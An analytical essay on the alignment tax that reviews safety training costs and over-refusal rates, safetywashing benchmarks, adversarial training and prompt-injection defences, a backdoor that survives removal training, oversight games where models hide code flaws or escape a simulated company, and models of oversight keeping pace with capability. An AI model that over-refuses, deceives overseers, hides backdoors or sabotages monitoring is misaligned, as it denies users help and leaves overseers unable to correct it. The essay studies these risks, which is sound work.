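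Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make their model refuse harmful requests effectively. This suggests that the model could already tell which requests were harmful and needed only a prompt to act on it. Methods that take little effort may work so well on current models because the training text already contains what people think about right and wrong. For problems that no person has understood, models may have no similar knowledge for these methods to bring out.

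Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove most of the loss by changing the training itself. In each step, developers compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the gradient for safety, g_s, points partly against the gradient for reasoning, g_r, their product g_s · g_r is negative, and the method takes out the part that conflicts:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

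Suppose a model has only two parameters, g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2). The −1 in g_s would weaken the model's reasoning, so the method uses (0, 2) instead, which keeps the rest of the safety adjustment without affecting reasoning.

A model with 7 billion parameters kept almost all of its general ability under this method, scoring 64.8 on average instead of 65.5, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. But it also became far too cautious, refusing 47.7% of the harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Additional training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3%. Much of the harm from safety training had shifted from mathematics and coding to ordinary helpfulness, which the usual benchmarks don't measure.

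All of these experiments used open models and fairly simple training methods. A company that trains for safety and capability together may lose much less performance, so we can't infer from these results how much the leading models lose. The results do show that the loss depends heavily on technique, and that safety training can reduce performance substantially even when it takes only a few minutes of computing.

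### Three costs with one name

People who disagree about the alignment tax are often talking about different things. One is how much safety work reduces the usefulness of current models. Another is how much harder a safe powerful system is expected to be to build than the powerful system developers are likely to build. A third is the gap between the nearest safe system and the nearest dangerous one.

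Suppose the easiest dangerous system would take 100 units of effort and the easiest safe one 400, and that developers have a 90% chance of building the dangerous one. The safe system would then take 300 units more than the dangerous one, and 270 more than the expected effort of 130 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400). Safety work on current products might improve them by 5 units, which would make today's tax −5. All three figures (300, 270 and −5) can be true together.

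The experiments described so far measure only how safety work affects the performance of today's models. An improvement is good news, but it doesn't bring the safe system any closer unless the same methods work on that system. It might even leave the safe system further behind the dangerous one. If RLHF makes chatbots more profitable, it attracts investment, which could make the dangerous system easier to build without making the safe one any easier.

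### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even today's alignment tax is hard to measure, because a safety score can improve when only the model's general capability has changed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on safety tests. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

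| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
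| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, some more closely than capability benchmarks track one another (an average correlation of 0.68). A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Claims of a negative tax have the same problem, because a method that raises both a capability score and a safety score of this kind may have improved only capability.

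Ren and colleagues advised researchers to report how closely any new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and to concentrate on problems that larger models alone will not solve. Some later benchmarks separate safety from capability better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with its answers to neutral questions, which are meant to show what it believes. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (correlation +0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Telling a model to be honest takes almost no effort, and it raised the honesty of one small Llama model by 12 points, though the model still lied often. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models misuse dangerous abilities, found only a weak relationship with general capability.

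Newer tests have problems of their own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of safety in AI agents, and found that the three they could run on most models ranked the same 18 models differently. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that calls everything unsafe catches all of them, and if p is the share of records that really are unsafe, it scores

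F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, p is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe from unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, two of the tests seemed to involve a trade-off (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models it disappeared (+0.02). Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak information (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety), but among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes more generally how safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to represent remains uncertain. When a method is said to have made a model much safer with little loss of capability, we should therefore be cautious about both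 the gain and the loss.

### What a richer project would gain

But if the measurements are right and the best current methods are cheap, a joint project would gain little from being able to afford more of them, because competing companies can afford them too. A race is unlikely to make a lab skip a safeguard that adds 1% to its computing costs or requires a few thousand training examples.

The project would gain more from methods that customers dislike, because without rivals it could accept a model that refused a fifth of borderline but harmless requests or scored nine points lower on reasoning. A company with such a model could lose users to a rival.

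More safety methods may reduce a model's usefulness than the published evidence suggests, because competition affects which methods companies use. For example, five equally effective safety methods might change a model's usefulness by +5%, 0%, −1%, −20% and −50%. If competing companies adopted only the first three, an observer who studied their models would find an average gain of about 1%, although the average for all five is a 13% loss. The small losses we observe may partly reflect which methods companies were willing to adopt.

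None of this evidence shows how much computing power undiscovered methods would need. A method for aligning superhuman AI might need as little as the ReLU, Yudkowsky's example, or it might need an enormous amount. RLHF needs little on models that people can check, but that is little help in guessing which.

Finding a low-cost method can still take a lot of computing power. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, for each of their main training runs, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. They also chose to train several small models instead of fewer capable ones, so it is unclear whether the method works on larger models. A leading company or a joint project could afford to test that.

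## Spending more computing power on adversarial training

We can learn little from low-cost safety methods about what a very large safety budget could achieve. Adversarial training is a better test, because developers can spend almost any amount on it and researchers can measure the results. The developer searches for inputs that make a model fail, trains the model to handle them correctly, and then searches again. For example, if a spam filter misses an obvious scam because of odd wording, the developer labels the message "spam" and adds it to the training data. As the model improves, its remaining failures become harder to find, so developers usually search harder in later rounds.

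### Attack and defence on the same scale

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on two families of open models. Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the researchers used versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

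Most of the tests were classification tasks, where a failure unambiguously means that the model classified an input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The models had to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests.

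Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. Each round added 200 newly found failures to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so the alignment tax was mainly computing power.

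But attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute an attacker would need to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted this against the defender's training compute, with both axes logarithmic, so that each doubling covers the same distance. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to the formula

A = k × D^b

where D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs, k depends on the model, and b is the slope of the line. If b is 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of attack. For every model size, the slope was below 1.

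Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. If the defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep succeeding on 2% of inputs, because 4^0.5 = 2. To make the attacker need ten times as much, the defender has to use a hundred times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has twice as much as before but needs only 1.41 times as much to maintain the 2% success rate, so the success rate rises.

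So if four companies pooled equal defence budgets to protect a single model, they would double the cost of attacking it. That gain is much smaller than the fourfold increase in spending might suggest, but it contradicts the strongest form of the objection, which is that adding resources achieves almost nothing.

The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's compute in these measurements is for a single input, so attacking a thousand targets would take a thousand times as much. A large AI developer also has far more compute than most attackers. A slope below 1 becomes a serious problem if attackers' compute grows as fast as the defender's, or if one successful attack is enough to cause great harm.

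### Larger models

In the same experiments, attackers had less of an advantage against larger models. In the formula, k was higher for these models, so attacking them took more computing power for the same amount used in defence. With a slope of 0.5, tripling k would help a defender as much as using nine times as much computing power for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than defending it. That would be well outside the range they tested, and they point out that larger models are more attractive targets.

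Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their spam results to find how the compute needed to keep a fixed-strength attack's success rate at or below 10% grows with model size. Across eight Pythia models, it grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much defence compute. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of the model's original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

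An exponent below 1 is good for the defender here, unlike a slope below 1 in the earlier comparison. Canale measured how the compute needed for a fixed level of protection grows as models grow, and it grew more slowly than the compute needed to build them. The calculation held the attacker's budget fixed. The exponent may also be too low, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably inflated their compute use. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be very informative.

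### The cheapest way in

A defence may greatly increase the compute needed for one attack while another still needs little. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) measured the compute needed to break the safeguards of ten open models with three kinds of attack. Its main measure is the average compute used per harmful request by the time half of the requests have succeeded. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, using the attacks that needed the most and the least compute. Compute is in trillions of operations, and the success rates are for a limit of ten steps per request.

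| Parameters | Expensive attack: compute | Expensive attack: success | Cheap attack: compute | Cheap attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The compute-heavy attack needed twenty times as much computing power on the largest model as on the smallest, while the lighter attack needed 2.8 times as much. The compute-heavy attack also became clearly less successful as models grew, so Ehghaghi and colleagues' description of success rates as similar across sizes holds only for the lighter attacks.

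Much of the twentyfold increase probably comes from the computing power needed to run a larger model, rather than from better safeguards. The largest model is about fifteen times the size of the smallest, and the attacker has to run it on every attempt. An attacker who can choose will use the method that takes less computing power, so the 2.8-fold increase is a better guide to how much protection the larger size added.

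The study also found that additional training could make a model easier to break. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has published versions from each stage of its post-training. The low-compute attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, in which the model imitated good answers, and on 90% after two further stages. A version of Qwen3 with dedicated safety training resisted one attack better than the ordinary version did, but the high-compute attack succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36% for the ordinary version. The safety training had used hostile requests in ordinary language, while the high-compute attack produces very different inputs.

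Howe and colleagues found a similar limit. Training against a strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. Larger models also kept most of their protection when the researchers altered the strong attack slightly, but no model was reliably protected when they altered it more. Canale found that when the models had trained only against a weak attack, the strong attack's success rate never fell below 15% at any measured amount of computing power. A developer who chose the wrong attack to train on could have kept adding computing power without reaching the 10% target.

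### An earlier result from image recognition

Researchers had met diminishing returns before, in programs that recognise images. Someone can change a picture so slightly that people don't notice and still make such a program misidentify it. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models to resist this, varying their size, training objective, training data and other settings. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of compute:

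accuracy = C × compute^0.01

Doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, which would take a model from 60% to 60.4%. Taken literally, the curve implies that reaching 66% would require almost 14,000 times as much compute. This exponent describes accuracy against a fixed attack, while the slope for language models describes the resources an attacker needs, so the two are not comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues drew a bleaker practical conclusion, though, and called for new methods instead of ever larger training runs.

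The field's past progress supports their view. On the same set of small images, the best accuracy under attack had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, far more than extra compute could have produced on that curve. When they analysed the 320 models, they found that artificially generated training images, the training objective and model size had the most influence.

Four months later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They beat the previous record with 20% less training compute by dividing compute better between model size and data. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute developers used, partly because the attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. They estimated that people's accuracy would level off near 90%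 too. Some of the missing accuracy was therefore due to a flaw in the test, which neither money nor a better method could fix.

### Changing the method

A developer who puts more computing power into the same method moves along the line, while a better method can raise the line or make it steeper. Howe and colleagues note that more efficient ways of finding failures already exist and might change the slope in the defender's favour.

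*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separately tested harder training examples and a better training objective as defences against prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads an email or web page containing an attacker's instructions and follows them. The strongest earlier defence had trained models on simple, fixed examples. Chen's team instead used adversarial training, making up to 240 attempts to find a damaging version of each example. This reduced the success of three attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5.

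They then changed the training objective. The earlier defence discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it would remain useful. But it compared the two models' behaviour on the inputs that contained the attack, where the original model was insecure. The new objective uses the original model's behaviour on the same input with the attack removed:

target behaviour (input with attack) = original behaviour (clean input)

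Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise an email that also contains an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. The old objective pulled the agent towards what the original model would do with this email, which might be to send the address. The new one pulled it towards the summary the original model would write if the email lacked that instruction. This change reduced the attacks' success by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6, with no noticeable loss of usefulness.

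The search for hard examples requires extra computing, but the new objective requires almost none. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 288 chip-hours. The researchers saved the examples and reused them to train a model with 27 billion parameters, which took only 56 chip-hours. Other developers could also use the saved examples without repeating the search. The three attacks succeeded against the larger model 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% under the earlier defence.

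Developers can also spend compute when the model is in use. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that, in tests on models that read both images and text, this extra computation adds more protection to models that adversarial training has already made robust than to models without that training.

### Failures that developers can recognise

OpenAI has applied adversarial training to a commercial model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to obey its developers' rules when a user or a document tried to override them. They then paid 127 people to try to make the model break those rules, with bounties for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Scores in science and mathematics held up, but users' preference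 for the model's style fell slightly.

The protection was weaker against an attacker that could learn. When the researchers trained another AI model to attack the defended one, its success rate started low but rose throughout training. They still consider scaling up compute through adversarial training "particularly promising", and propose training attacker and defender together. But they suspect this would work only on tasks that a program can grade, because otherwise the two models might learn to get high scores from a faulty grader instead of getting better at attack and defence.

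This condition is easy to meet when the rule is never to reveal a password, because a program can check whether the password appears in the answer. Nobody has a similar check for whether a superhuman system's research plan is honest. More compute would let developers search more of such a system's outputs, but they would still need a way to recognise a failure.

Like Anthropic's classifiers, adversarial training mainly protects a model against outsiders. A model that resisted every outsider could still pursue goals its developers never intended. Canale tested a case closer to that danger. He planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models, so that each gave a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and then tried to remove it with further training. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor, but it survived in four of the five models when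 the examples left the trigger out.

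## Two models of whether oversight can keep up with capability

Scalable oversight is meant to let people recognise a system's failures even when the system is more capable than its overseer. Two groups of researchers have modelled mathematically how well it might work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer would catch a stronger system. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, asked whether research on oversight would keep pace with research on capability if AI systems did both. In each model, we can vary what a richer project could buy, such as more levels of oversight or more labour, separately from the quality of the oversight methods.

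### Oversight as a game

Chess organisations use Elo ratings to predict who will win a game. Only the difference between the two ratings matters. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and the system it oversees has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins 50% of the time. It wins about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points.

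Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to evade it the Houdini. They had 14 language models play four oversight games and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They compared each model's ratings with its general Elo, which is its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

The two roles need separate ratings because greater general ability may help one more than the other. In noughts and crosses, for example, a toddler can't play at all, an older child improves with practice, and two perfect players always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues expected the same pattern in any game, with a player's rating staying flat at first, then rising with general ability, then levelling off. For oversight, the important question is whether the Guard's rating rises faster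 with general ability than the Houdini's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The overseer; debaters hardly improve | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, work out which player is secretly the enemy | The overseer, though both improve | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | The attacker | 10.0% |
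| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer; the AI hardly improves | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the predicted benefit of oversight at this gap is less than two percentage points. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win, so a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

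All four figures are extrapolations. The weakest model in the experiments had a general Elo of 1103 and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, had 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that they would not flatten. This assumption matters most in Backdoor Code. The low prediction for the overseer there depends on the attackers' steep line continuing upwards, but even the strongest attackers succeeded only about half the time against the weakest reviewers.

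There is some reason to doubt that it would. An attacker in this game has to write a flaw that passes the program's ordinary tests, works on an input the attacker chooses, and escapes the reviewer's notice. Stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. A model whose flaws nearly all worked could gain more only by hiding them better. However, these flaws were often obvious to people, and a capable system attacking a large real codebase could spread a flaw across many files.

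The games also leave out much of what makes oversight hard. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model simulating an escape on instruction may behave very differently from one actually trying to escape. In Debate, they assumed that the two debaters opposed each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### What more levels of oversight can buy

A project that cannot directly oversee a much stronger system could try to do so in steps. People or a trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the target system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A well-funded project could train and study many intermediate models, so more resources can increase the number of levels.

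Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest version of the model, general ability helps overseers and attackers equally. Let G be the total gap in general Elo, n the number of steps, and h the head start that the method gives an overseer over an attacker of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − h)/400))]^n

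Take a gap of 1,200 points, and let the project choose the best number of steps.

| Overseer's head start (h) | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 400 points | 1% | 6 | 19% |
| 800 points | 9% | 7 | 83% |

If the method gives the overseer no head start, adding steps doesn't help. Two steps of 600 points each are slightly worse than one step of 1,200, because the overseer has to win twice. With a head start of 400 points, six steps are far better than one, but a seventh would lower the chance of success. At that point, raising the head start to 800 points helps more than adding any number of steps. A project therefore has to discover a method that favours the overseer before paying for more steps can help.

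In the calculations for the four real games, success generally fell as the gap grew, even with the best number of levels. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, an earlier blog post with the same title as the paper, reported that the overseer's chance of success drops quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In the later paper, success in Debate instead levels off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

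The formula also treats each step as a separate game. A real chain could be worse, because a model that deceived its overseer at the second step would be the trusted overseer at the third. A developer would also have to repeat the whole process for later systems. If each repetition had an independent 83% chance of success, the chance of never losing control would fall below half after four repetitions.

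### The race equations

Elo games describe a contest between two systems at one moment. Li and colleagues model how capability and oversight grow over time when AI systems do the research on both. They take the capability half of their model from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. GovAI, which researches AI governance, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

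Let A stand for capability and S for oversight capability, which includes alignment, monitoring and control. The amount of automated research labour is kA, so it grows in proportion to capability. A fixed share of it, θ, works on oversight, and the rest works on capability. In words:

growth of capability = a constant × the effect of ideas getting harder to find × the effect of labour on capability

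growth of oversight = a constant × the effect of ideas getting harder to find × the effect of labour on oversight

In symbols:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

The exponent λ measures returns to labour. At the working paper's central value of 1.40, doubling the labour makes research about 2.6 times as fast. The exponent β, with a central value of 1.01, measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The oversight equation has its own versions of both. It also contains A, because copies of the same AI systems do both capability and oversight research, so oversight research speeds up whenever capability improves.

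If λ is greater than β, the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty. Capability then grows faster and faster, and in the equations it reaches infinity on a finite date. Chan and colleagues interpret this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress.

### When the share of labour matters

Li and colleagues ask what happens to the ratio S/A as that date approaches. The answer depends on what we'll call the net returns to each kind of research, which are λ_S − β_S for oversight and λ − β (here 0.39) for capability.

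If oversight has lower net returns than capability, S/A goes to zero for every fixed share. If oversight has higher net returns, S/A grows without limit for every fixed share, even a small one. Only when the two are exactly equal does the share determine the final ratio. (If λ_S is itself below 0.39, oversight does even worse and stops at a finite level while capability grows without limit.)

The share drops out because it affects the ratio only through a constant. Solving the two equations gives, at high levels of capability,

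S/A ≈ constant × A^((net returns to oversight − net returns to capability) / β_S)

A bigger share makes the constant bigger, but if the exponent is negative, the second factor falls towards zero as A grows, and no constant can offset that forever.

Because the comparison uses a difference, oversight research can fall behind even if it has a higher ratio of λ to β, another common measure. That ratio is about 1.39 for capability. If λ_S were 0.6 and β_S were 0.3, the ratio for oversight would be 2, but its net returns would be only 0.3, too low to keep up.

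To see how the share and the returns interact, set c, c_S, k and β_S to 1, and let capability and oversight both start at 1. The equations then give

S = 1 + B × (A^(λ_S − 0.39) − 1), where B = θ^(λ_S) / ((1 − θ)^1.4 × (λ_S − 0.39))

Suppose λ_S is 1.19, so oversight has net returns of 0.19, and oversight receives 5% of the labour. B is then about 0.038. When capability has grown a thousandfold, A^0.8 is about 251, so S is 1 + 0.038 × 250, or about 10.5. Oversight has therefore improved about tenfold, and S/A is 0.011. The table repeats the calculation for two labour shares and three levels of net returns.

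| Net returns to oversight | Share of labour | S/A at 10 times the starting capability | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (lower than capability) | 5% | 0.12 | 0.011 | 0.0024 |
| 0.19 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 0.39 (equal) | 5% | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.39 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.49 (higher) | 5% | 0.11 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 0.49 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

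The theorem describes what happens if each row continues to the right forever. The ratio keeps falling in the first two rows, settles at a level set by the share in the middle two, and eventually rises in the last two.

Over any limited range, though, the share matters a lot. At a thousand times the starting capability, a project with poor returns and a 20% share has a ratio of 0.064, nearly three times that of a project with good returns and a 5% share. The project with good returns overtakes the other only at about 30,000 times the starting capability. That crossover depends on the constants chosen for the example, but a better exponent can always take a long time to make up for a smaller budget.

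### A share that rises with capability

The theorem covers only fixed shares. In a separate result, Li and colleagues let the share of labour taken away from capability research rise as capability improves. A share that rises fast enough prevents the explosion, whereas a constant share only delays it.

They suppose that the share left for capability research shrinks as A^(−γ), where A is capability relative to today's. The threshold is γ = 1 − β/λ, or about 0.279 at the working paper's central values. At that threshold, the diverted share is 47% at ten times today's capability, 85% at a thousand times, and about 98% at a million times.

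At this threshold, capability grows exponentially. The labour left for capability research grows as A^0.721, and raising that to the power 1.40 gives A^1.01. This cancels the growing difficulty of finding ideas, A^(−1.01), and leaves growth proportional to A. If the share rises more slowly, capability still explodes, and if it rises faster, growth is slower than exponential.

The result concerns only capability, so it holds even if the diverted labour does nothing for safety. A project could use it all to cure diseases and would still avoid the explosion. It therefore requires no knowledge of alignment, only the authority to take labour away from capability research, which a lab with close rivals would find hard to use. (Deliberate slowing raises further questions of its own.)

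But preventing an explosion does not ensure that oversight keeps up. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows exponentially and the share of labour working on oversight tends to 100%, yet S/A goes to zero. Here λ_S is 1 and β_S is 2, so oversight becomes harder much faster than extra labour can offset. If S starts at 1, by the time capability has grown a hundredfold, 90% of the labour works on oversight and S/A is 0.13. By the time capability has grown ten-thousandfold, the figures are 99% and 0.014.

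Li and colleagues do not solve the general problem of a changing share. At this threshold, however, if all the diverted labour works on oversight, the equations imply that S eventually grows as A^(λ_S/β_S). Oversight then keeps up whenever λ_S is at least as large as β_S, which means its net returns need only be 0 or more, compared with at least 0.39 under a fixed share. The project in the first row of the earlier table, with net returns of 0.19, fell permanently behind with a fixed 5% share, but it would eventually pull ahead with the rising share. Raising the share as capability grows can therefore change the long-run outcome, even though choosing a larger fixed share cannot.

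### Does S/A measure safety?

Li and colleagues call the use of S/A as a measure of adequate oversight a modelling assumption. It is easiest to defend if oversight works like an Elo game. The Elo formula gives the same predictions as

P = S / (S + A)

if S and A are the two players' strengths on a scale where every 400 points of Elo multiplies strength by ten. A ratio of 0.1 is then the familiar 400-point gap, with a 9% chance for the overseer. A ratio that goes to zero means a gap that grows without limit and an overseer that almost always loses.

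Some methods might work even at a very low ratio. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, under idealised assumptions, certain forms of debate favour the truth even against much stronger opponents. If a practical method had this property, overseers would need enough ability to run it correctly but would not have to improve in step with capability. The experiments with Debate give this idea limited support. Stronger debaters gained hardly any advantage, but the judges' accuracy was still close to chance at the larger gap.

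A ratio can also improve while the situation gets worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) instead defines an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it receives. A project that needs 100 reviews a week and completes 90 misses 10. If it later needs 1,000 and completes 950, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the project misses 50 a week. When one missed act of sabotage could be catastrophic, the number of misses may matter more than the ratio.

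The race equations are also optimistic in counting all AI labour assigned to oversight as honest and useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that if AI systems help write the monitors, evaluations and logs that will later oversee AI systems, a misaligned system could attack that oversight. The reviewers also doubt that human review capacity will grow with the volume of AI output. The equations could therefore show S rising as monitoring code and test results accumulate, even if people were no more able to rely on them.

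### Returns that change

The theorem assumes that returns stay constant while capability grows many times over, and there is little reason to expect that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still need people. In that model, long-run returns depend on the smaller of two rates: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast the limit that human-only tasks place on research loosens as their share shrinks.

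For oversight, λ_S could move in either direction. If people still have to judge whether results are trustworthy after AI has automated everything else, extra AI labour will add less and less, and λ_S will fall. But if researchers found a reliable way to delegate that judgement to AI, λ_S could rise sharply. A single pair of exponents can't describe the field both before and after such a discovery.

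Even the capability figures are very uncertain. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that λ/β lies between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability. Using a distribution that matches this range, they calculate about a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it doesn't, there is no explosion and the theorem does not apply. They do not estimate λ_S and β_S, but recommend that researchers measure them alongside the budget for oversight.

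### Limits and dates

The world may never get close to the limit that the theorem describes. Li and colleagues show that if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it speeds up research, however short, capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows more generally that a fixed time for each round of improvement rules out a singularity, however quickly the improvements grow. Progress could still be extremely fast, but decision-makers would care about particular dates and levels of capability.

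In the race model, a larger oversight budget delays the explosion. The time until the explosion is proportional to (1 − θ)^(−λ), where θ is the share of labour devoted to oversight, so a project that devotes 20% has about 27% longer than one that devotes 5%. If the explosion would take 17 months with no labour diverted, the 20% share would delay it to about 23 months and the 5% share to about 18. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that fixed spending on safety is useless.

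Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a limited period directly. A lab initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and after 18 months its AI outperforms the top human experts. At each moment there is some hazard of permanently losing control, and safety knowledge multiplies that hazard by e^(−S), where S is now the stock of knowledge. If s is the share of compute for safety, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to

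½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the initial share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8% speeds up learning by 36%.

These modest gains still have a large effect, because knowledge reduces the hazard at every later point. In one scenario the lab has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, reduces this to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the initial chance is 25%, the same kind of policy reduces it to 14%.

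The figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value as models become more capable, which Yudkowsky doubts. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, moving compute from customers to safety research would not reduce the danger. The calculation shows how much a bigger budget could achieve in a short time, assuming that safety research works.

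### Better knowledge as better returns

New knowledge about oversight can raise c_S or improve the exponents in the race equations. A tool that let every automated researcher run twice as many useful experiments would double c_S. Like a larger budget, this would raise S/A at every level of capability without changing the long-run outcome. A discovery that made later discoveries easier, or whose results kept working on stronger models, would improve the exponents. In the example where oversight's net returns are 0.19, lowering β_S from 1 to 0.8 would be enough to match capability's 0.39. Raising c_S is similar to raising the line in adversarial training, while improving the exponents is similar to making it steeper.

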